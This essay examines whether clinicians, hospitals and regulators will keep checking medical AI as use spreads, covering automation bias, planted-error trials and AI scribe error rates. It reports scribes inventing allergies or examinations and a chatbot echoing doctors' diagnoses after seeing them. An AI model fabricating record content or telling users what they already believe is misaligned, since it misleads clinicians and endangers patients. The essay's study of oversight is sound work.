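# Whether doctors and hospitals will keep checking medical AI as its use spreads

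## What checking medical AI involves and why growth might weaken it

Medical AI is software, usually built with machine learning, that does part of the work of medical care. It marks suspicious areas on scans, estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, drafts consultation notes or suggests replies to patients' messages. All of it makes mistakes, so the usual safeguard is to have a person check it. This may be a doctor looking at one result, a hospital team testing a product or an official deciding whether a company may sell it. Professional scrutiny means any such checking by someone who could reject what they check. Hospitals, companies and regulators rely on it when they argue that a tool is safe to use, but it is unclear whether it will keep working as use spreads.

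### Three levels of scrutiny

In case review, the level closest to the patient, a clinician checks one AI output against the patient or the record before it takes effect. For example, a family doctor might use an AI scribe, which is software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. If the draft reads "no chest pain" but the doctor remembers the patient mentioning some, the doctor corrects the line before signing.

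In local evaluation, a hospital tests the tool on a group of its own patients, before or after the tool goes live. A radiology department might run a fracture-detection product on several hundred of last year's wrist X-rays with known diagnoses to decide whether to switch the product on.

Regulatory authorisation is permission from a public authority to sell the product. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a company with new software for spotting bleeding on head scans would typically have to show the FDA that the software is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to something already on the market.

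A doctor who reads drafts one at a time can find a wrong sentence, but has little chance of noticing that the tool does worse with older patients or that its accuracy has slipped since a software update, a change called drift. To find those problems, somebody has to count errors across hundreds of cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Their examples are a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watching for drift over many cases, and a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to force retraining. They add that whoever oversees the tool needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and the power to act on it.

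FDA authorisation has large gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the FDA's oversight, including software for administrative support, electronic patient records and some programs that recommend a diagnosis or treatment to a professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA also evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Authorised devices have seldom been tested for their effects on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, and found that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission. Much of the checking is therefore left to case review.

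### How far use has spread

The best recent figures on physicians come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which drew 1,692 US respondents in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% said they had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who are unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so 72% is the figure comparable with 38%. The average number of applications per physician rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026. The 2026 questionnaire listed 17 possible uses where the earlier one listed 15, which may explain a little of the rise. These are self-reports from volunteers, and physicians who like AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

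Most of this use is reading and writing. The most common task is summarizing medical research (39%), followed by discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), visit notes and billing codes (28%), and chart summaries (28%). Only 17% reported using AI to assist with diagnosis.

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of authorised AI devices in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. The list has 335 authorisations dated 2025, up from 235 for 2024. All but 61 of the devices went through the equivalence route. The count could understate or overstate how widely medical AI has spread. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and warns that it is incomplete.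 An authorised device may also be in use at very few hospitals.

According to Mesko, no device on the list uses generative AI, the kind of model that produces text. But physicians mostly use AI for text, so the uses that have spread fastest among them are largely ones that no FDA reviewer has looked at, which leaves the checking to hospitals and doctors.

### The argument for erosion

The argument that wider use of medical AI weakens checking has five premises. Each has a decent objection, though some objections are stronger than others.

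AI outputs can multiply much faster than the hours clinicians have for reading them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the reviewer time each one needs for a proper look, and C is the time reviewers have. When reviews need more time than that, either some outputs go unread or all of them get less attention. Both lower the detection rate, the share of AI errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. Naito also shows that if the load compounds, hiring only delays the problem. With load growing 30% a year and capacity otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays the shortfall by 2.6 years.

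Naito raises an objection to applying the model to hospitals. The model describes patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone may submit, but a hospital with a fixed medical staff controls its caseload, so review there may keep pace. The objection is fair for the number of patients, but less so for the number of AI outputs per patient. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends three minutes checking each AI-drafted note, checking takes an hour. If the doctor also spends two minutes checking a chart summary for each patient and one minute on each of 30 drafted message replies, the total rises to two hours and ten minutes with the same number of patients.

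A second difficulty is that as tools improve, their errors become rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in some later laboratory experiments, untrained observers missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in a tenth of the images or fewer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time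 and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Experts also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of an urban hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that the rate of cancer in the radiologists' daily reading hardly changed. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Readers missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to the summary in *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because a reading session differs from a working day in other ways, and readers may try harder when they know they are being studied. Still, the result agrees with the laboratory findings,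 and it comes from trained readers and real images.

When targets are rare, one thing that changes is how readily searchers report one. This matters for the obvious remedy of planting extra targets to keep people alert. In medical AI, these would be seeded errors, mistakes deliberately put into AI outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a simulated screening task in which fake targets raised detection, but false alarms almost tripled in one experiment, so people had become readier to say yes without getting better at telling the difference. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (January 2026) reports some success with known targets and feedback. The main objection to applying these findings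 to medical AI is that most of them concern searching images, and reading a paragraph for a wrong dose or an invented symptom is a different task.

Clinicians also come to trust reliable tools, and that trust can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. A clinician may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that automation bias is worse under time pressure and heavy workload. It distinguishes this bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that nearly always works. A complacent doctor doesn't check the output, while a biased one checks it, has doubts and accepts it anyway. Trials have tested automation bias directly by giving doctors wrong advice from a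 chatbot.

AI-written text may weaken checking further. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that if doctors read a fluent, complete diagnostic story before forming their own view, their job changes from working out what is wrong to approving the AI's account of it.

The objection is that trusting a reliable tool is mostly right, and harmful only when people trust the tool more than its reliability justifies. Radiologists are divided. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 of them in the Netherlands and Switzerland for *From resistance to reliance* (2026). Seven raised automation bias or dependence as a worry, mostly for the future, while one expected AI to make radiologists more alert because they would want to catch its mistakes.

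Clinicians need skill to recognise when a tool is wrong, and they may lose that skill if they stop doing the task themselves, which is called deskilling. Trainees may never acquire it. One of the radiologists in those interviews compared training with constant AI support to learning to drive only in automatic cars. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of physicians were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss in students and residents, and 28% were concerned about their own. Xu and colleagues acknowledge, as an objection to their own thesis, that most of the evidence so far consists of conceptual argument, studies of a single point in time and simulations, and that little of it follows clinicians over time. Measurements from Polish colonoscopy centres are among the data that bear on the objection.

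The last premise is that hospitals buy many of these tools to save time, and careful checking uses up the time saved. AHRQ notes that clinicians may have to review less carefully to get the benefit that justified the tool. All 18 radiologists in the interviews named time saved as a key factor in whether they would use AI, and two said that even very high accuracy would not make up for a program that slowed them down much. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, argue that clinicians have a finite "verification budget" for checking AI, and that managers tend to fill the saved time with more appointments. One clinician they cite described a job offer that came with AI tools and an expectation of at least 21 patients a day. Their evidence is 39 comments from five Reddit discussions, where unhappy people are surely over-represented, so it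 shows that this happens but not how often. Where it does happen, Naito's point that hospitals control their caseload offers no reassurance, because they use that control to increase it.

However, checking a draft can take much less time than writing one, so a doctor might read every line and still save time. Studies of AI scribes report shorter documentation times, but times would also fall if doctors had stopped reading the drafts.

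### Vigilance as a safeguard

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a two-page JAMA commentary with no new data, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that people err and that their vigilance is an unreliable basis for safety. They concluded that designers should find ways to make human vigilance work better. They were challenging an assumption that had become standard in guidance from the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization, which all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.

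Writers since then have mostly agreed, and they object on grounds of fairness as well as safety. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors wrote of "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in a viewpoint that Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that the arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Their article opens with a thyroid nodule that a specialist thinks is a harmless cyst but an AI tool flags as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may go through needless and harmful care. If the specialist overrides it, they must write a justification for skipping the biopsy, and they face liability for a late diagnosis if the tool was right. Even a doctor with no automation bias therefore has a reason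 to accept the flag.

They disagree more about what to do about it. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, sets out the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument. He wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited checking roles for now, with training and support. In the longer run, he wants them to evaluate AI as an independent tool that works without constant clinician oversight. That would mean relying less on case review and more on local evaluation and authorisation, both of which would need to be much stronger than they are now.

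This literature contains more commentary than measurement, and commentators citing one another can make a claim look better tested than it is. *From authoring to editing* (October 2026) notes that a doctor's review of an AI scribe's draft works as a safeguard only if the doctor is competent at reviewing and actually does the review, and that published evidence addresses neither condition. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (May 2026), a review of reviews, found many accounts of over-reliance and reduced scrutiny but described the pooled results on clinicians working with language models as highly imprecise.

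*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which some physicians had to form their own assessment independently, a technique known as cognitive forcing. It did not improve their oversight, and the results suggested that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect at all. The researchers do not rule out that cognitive forcing would help in more realistic settings or with dedicated training. They suggest that hospitals and developers share the accountability, since both can watch for faults across many cases and are not treating a patient at the time.

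### Missed errors, per note and in total

Even if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as use grows, patients may not be worse off, because the tool may be improving at the same time. With AI-drafted notes, for example, the number of errors that get through is the number of notes, times the share with an error, times the share of errors that reviewers miss.

| | Notes | Notes with an error | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Passed per 100 notes |
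|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early use | 100,000 | 5% (5,000) | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Wide use, weaker checking | 1,000,000 | 1% (10,000) | 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| Wide use, checking holds | 1,000,000 | 1% (10,000) | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

Between early use and wide use with weaker checking, the tool's error rate falls to a fifth of what it was, and the share of errors that reviewers catch halves from 80% to 40%. Undetected errors fall from 1% of notes to 0.6%, but their total rises from 1,000 to 6,000. If reviewers had still caught 80% of errors, only 2,000 would have gone undetected, so weaker checking accounts for 4,000 of the 6,000.

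A patient deciding whether to worry about the note from today's appointment should look at the error rate, which has improved. Drafts are now accurate enough that even if doctors stopped checking them altogether, the patient would face the same 1% risk as in the early days. Reporting only the total number of errors hides this improvement and makes a safer tool look more dangerous because more people use it. The total should also be compared with the errors doctors would have made if they had typed the extra 900,000 notes themselves.

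The total number of errors matters to the people who deal with the consequences. Six thousand wrong notes mean six times as many chances of a wrong prescription or a missed allergy, and a single fault in a widely used tool can affect every hospital that uses it at once. Anyone looking only at the rate would also miss the 4,000 errors that better checking would have stopped, because 0.6% looks like progress unless it is compared with the 0.2% that better checking would have achieved.

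Reviewers in the example catch 4,000 errors in both the early and later periods, so a hospital that counts corrections would see no change. A doctor who used to find a mistake in every 25 notes now finds one in every 250, and would reasonably attribute that to a better tool, which is partly correct. To learn that the detection rate has halved, the hospital would have to identify errors without relying on its reviewers, for instance by planting some or by having a second person check a sample of signed notes against the recordings.

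## Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot

In a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's advice to doctors. The journal NEJM AI published their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in 2026.

All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations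 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's register entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Participating doctors earned a point for each plausible diagnosis, up to three, and one or two points for each correct account of the findings for and against it. They could also earn up to two points for their top choice and up to two for each of three proposed next steps.

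| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points per case, and about 37 points for the top choice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, the 28-point loss rises to about 40 points among the doctors who did consult it.

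Twenty hours of training did not stop doctors from accepting wrong answers. How much the training helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse. A hospital that relies on a course to prevent automation bias should still expect its doctors to accept many of a chatbot's errors.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Two other studies suggest different answers. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to use AI scored 42.6% with conventional sources and 71.4% when they could also use a language model. If the two trials' cases were equally hard, which is very uncertain, the doctors in the later trial still did much better than they would have done without AI, even though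 half the advice they got was wrong. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

### How the result might differ in practice

The trial's error rate was very high. For comparison, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, cites a benchmark of 31 language models on real requests for specialist advice, in which the potential for severe harm arose in up to 22.2% of cases. If wrong advice lowers the score on a case by 28 points, a tool that is wrong in 22% of cases would lower the average score by about 6 points, and one that is wrong in 5% would lower it by 1.4 points.

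But 28 points may be too low because of the low-prevalence effect. Doctors in the trial had three errors to catch in little over an hour, while in a clinic weeks might pass between errors. Even if doctors scored zero every time the advice was wrong, though, a tool with a 5% error rate would lower their average score by only about 4 points. The average loss per patient would therefore be smaller than in the trial, but the loss for a patient whose doctor got wrong advice could be up to three times as large.

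The effect of using written cases is harder to estimate. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or repeat an examination, and may find something that contradicts the AI. But the trial gave doctors twelve and a half uninterrupted minutes per case, and many doctors have less. Wrong advice could also have almost no effect in practice if doctors make little use of the AI's text. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but nobody planted errors in the chatbot's output, so that trial did not test whether doctors would have caught them.

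ChatGPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which lowers the total harm, but this matters less to the trial's main result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. However, doctors would probably believe a wrong answer more readily if it came from a model with a better record.

No one followed the doctors over time, either. Months of good advice could make them less careful, or they could learn which mistakes the tool tends to make, if someone tells them when it was wrong. There is little basis for estimating either effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most measured short-term performance on a task.

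### Warnings beside the advice

The same group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in AI to be offered ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two added warnings. Both groups had six cases and could again choose whether to read the recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

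One warning was a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets. The other was a confidence rating for the case in hand, shown as a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating from three language models of different families. According to the trial's register entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, red meant that the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green meant 100%, though even green came with a caution.

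Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14 points that doctors lost in the earlier trial, but the two results are only loosely comparable. The later trial used a changed model and gave nobody error-free advice, so it cannot show how much of the harm from wrong advice the warnings prevented. It also cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light.

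The light may also help less in practice because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Models may be more likely to share real errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with doctors on 2,133 written cases and found that the models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong. The light may therefore be green when all the models make the same mistake.

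### Answering before looking

A different proposal, made in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), is for hospitals to require clinicians to record their own judgement in every case before they see the AI's, and to treat disagreement as a warning. The reasoning is that a doctor who has already written "pulmonary embolism" will notice if the AI answers "pneumonia", whereas a doctor who reads "pneumonia" first may never think of the embolism.

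Some evidence supports having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But Liu and colleagues analyzed 52 clinical studies and found that clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging first, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*.

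In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether 70 US doctors did better when they saw the answer from a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional sources. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

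This result is only limited evidence against having doctors answer first, because nobody had planted errors in the AI's advice. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, so doctors who deferred to it usually gained. Answering first is meant to help when the AI is wrong, and testing that would require a trial that combines Everett's two orders with errors like Qazi's. Such a trial might not find a benefit, since an independent assessment did not improve physicians' oversight in the cognitive forcing experiment described earlier.

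Although they had not planned to study it, Everett and colleagues also found that the chatbot was more likely to list a doctor's diagnoses after being given them. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot, which had been told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, against 3% when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation. The obvious fix is to withhold the doctor's answer from the model until both have finished.

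Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor who sees 20 such patients a day, that adds 19 to 31 minutes. These were hard cases that took more than ten minutes each, so routine ones should add less time. Settling disagreements also takes time. Amoei and colleagues propose sending each one to an independent second clinician, and in their worked example the doctor and the AI disagree on 14% of cases, or about three of those 20 patients.

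### The argument that review makes care worse

Some people think hospitals should plan to remove the doctor from these tasks. In August 2026 JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct it is likely to make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that one co-author runs an AI health company, Curai Health, and another has investments in it and in OpenAI.

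The arithmetic behind the argument is sound. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 of those errors but overturns 45 of the 900 right answers. The number of wrong answers rises from 100 to 105. Now suppose the AI improves until it is wrong in only 20 cases, while the reviewer still corrects 40% of errors and overturns 5% of right answers. The reviewer then corrects 8 errors and overturns 49 right answers, which leaves 61 wrong answers, about three times as many as the AI alone would have produced.

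In general, review reduces errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × w

where e is the AI's error rate, d is the detection rate and w is the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With a detection rate of 40%, a reviewer of the weaker AI can afford to overturn one right answer in 23. For the better AI it is one in 123. So review can become harmful as a tool improves even if reviewers stay just as alert. The formula counts every error equally, however, and catching one fatal mistake may be worth several unnecessary tests.

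The evidence that doctors using AI do worse than AI alone begins with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, which barely changed their scores, although GPT-4 did far better by itself. The Nature Medicine comment also lists a 2025 trial by Goh's group on managing patients and one by McDuff and colleagues on difficult published cases. The table adds the earlier trial in Pakistan and the one by Everett and colleagues.

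| Trial | Doctor | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Earlier trial in Pakistan, 2025 | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |

The AI working alone scores highest in every row, which supports the essay. But its lead over doctors using it ranges from less than one point to 16, and in Everett's trial the difference could have been due to chance. That trial used the same cases as Goh's 2024 trial and a similar model, but its doctors gained far more from the AI, perhaps because the system set out where doctor and AI disagreed. Everett's doctors also had more experience with chatbots. How much doctors hold the AI back seems to depend a good deal on how they work with it.

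Emanuel and his co-authors also rely on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that where AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance. There is little pooled evidence on language models in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could pool only two studies of diagnostic and management scores. Doctors with AI scored 4.9 points higher than doctors without it, but a new study might find anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Doctors with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

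The main weakness of the case for autonomy, as its authors concede, is that most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which someone has already gathered the facts into a written case and left out most of the irrelevant ones. The Nature Medicine comment includes one test on real emergency patients, in which OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors. That test used only text and did not measure how doctors would have done with the model's help.

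John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't answer the claim about accuracy. Comparing which cases doctors and AI get wrong is a better way to answer it.

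### Why it matters which cases each gets wrong

Suppose a doctor is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a hospital can choose between two AI tools. Tool A is wrong in only 50 cases, but the doctor is also wrong in 40 of them. Tool B is wrong in 100 cases, but its errors are independent of the doctor's, so both are wrong in about 10 cases (10% of 10% of 1,000).

| Per 1,000 cases | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
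| Tool wrong | 50 | 100 |
| Doctor and tool both wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Only one of them wrong | 70 | 180 |

If only the doctor or only the tool is wrong, they disagree, and a second clinician can review the case. But if both are wrong, they may agree, and the case goes unreviewed. Suppose the second clinician settles 90% of disagreements correctly and nobody catches the shared errors. The hospital then ends up with 47 wrong answers using tool A and 28 using tool B, compared with 50 if tool A worked alone. Although tool B is less accurate than tool A, pairing it with the doctor leads to fewer wrong answers as long as the second clinician settles at least 73% of disagreements correctly, but it also creates more than twice as many disagreements to settle.

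Doctors and models make partly different errors. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, the models left the right diagnosis off their list of five in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual doctor had named it in 30% to 38% of those. Adding one doctor's answers improved every model's results, even though most of the models outperformed the average doctor. This counts against the claim that once AI is better than doctors, it must do better alone than in any combination with them. However, the gain was smallest for the best model, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier, so doctors may have less to add to current models.

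Those doctors never saw the models' answers. The researchers combined the two lists with a formula, which kept the doctors' errors independent of the models'. Automation bias removes that independence. If the doctor in the example reads tool B's answer first and accepts a third of the 90 errors they would otherwise have caught, the shared errors rise from 10 to 40, the same as with tool A. The doctor would also get some right answers from the tool, which account for the gains in the trials of doctors using AI.

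Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a tool, hospitals have clinicians and the AI answer the same cases separately and measure how often both are wrong. In their example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The researchers suggest rejecting a tool if this overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, and checking more cases or restricting the tool's use if the result is too uncertain to tell.

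They know of no hospital that has published such an audit, which would be difficult because it would probably need so many cases. At those error rates, a doctor and an AI whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right answer in 20,000 cases for a single tool, let alone repeat the work after each major software update, so they would probably have to pool their cases.

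## AI scribes and the doctor's signature

Doctors who use an AI scribe are better placed to catch its mistakes than the doctors in the diagnostic trials were to catch a chatbot's. They took part in the consultation, so they already know most of what the note should say. They also sign the note, which makes them responsible for its contents. But the signature doesn't show how much of the note they read before approving it.

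### From the consultation to the signed note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes how AI scribes usually work. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech recognition software turns it into a transcript that marks who is speaking. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. The doctor edits and approves the draft before it goes into the record.

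Both software steps can go wrong. In a test of ten speech recognition systems on orthodontic records read aloud, one system turned an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. Systems also mishear or drop small sounds such as "uh-uh", which may be the patient's whole answer to a question. In the second step, the language model selects what to include, so it can leave out something important even when the transcript is perfect. O'Kane and colleagues note that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

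Some products make checking easier. Abridge, a widely used American scribe, shows the note beside the transcript and lets doctors highlight any part of the note to see the words it is based on, according to *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026). This helps doctors check a suspicious sentence, but if something is missing from the note, there is nothing to highlight. To find omissions with this tool, the doctor would have to read the transcript. Doctors in the study recorded roughly 20 minutes of audio per note. At 150 spoken words a minute, that is about 3,000 words, which would take more than 12 minutes to read.

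Few doctors have 12 spare minutes per patient, so most presumably check the draft against their memory. How well that works depends partly on how soon they check. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors who had agreed to rate their drafts did so a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. By then they could have seen several other patients.

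### How often the drafts are wrong

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count of errors in AI scribes' notes. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. They took about 100 of the consultations from existing UK and US collections and wrote the rest. An AI model searched the notes and picked out 5,898 possible errors that seemed important enough to check. Two AI reviewers checked each one against the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 findings, in 177 notes (31.3%). Some findings describe the same mistake, so the researchers estimate there were about 265 distinct errors.

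The largest group concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, and all three sometimes recorded planned tests or treatments as done.

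The test made some errors more likely than they would be in a hospital. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and they often made up a name or sex that nobody had mentioned. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

A bigger uncertainty is how strict the reviewers should be. Fox and colleagues compared four ways of reviewing 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 possible errors.

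| Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Model B, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Model A, told to review leniently | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The strict panel upheld about 4% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88%. The same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97% depending on the standard, so a hospital comparing two companies' published rates learns little unless both used the same one.

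Neither figure is the true rate. One doctor agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 they saw. But the two also agreed with all 13 rejected findings mixed in. Either the strict panel rejects many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags. The strict figure is still the better guide to danger, because 476 of the 617 findings with a severity grade were errors that could plausibly affect the patient's care or safety. The lenient figure is closer to how much tidying a careful doctor faces.

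Doctors at Davis found problems about as often as the strict panel did. In the two-month pilot there in 2024, doctors rated 356 drafts from their own visits and found some problem in about a third. Omissions affected 18% of drafts, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found. The doctors thought 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan, that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The true share may be higher, since doctors could rate only the errors they noticed.

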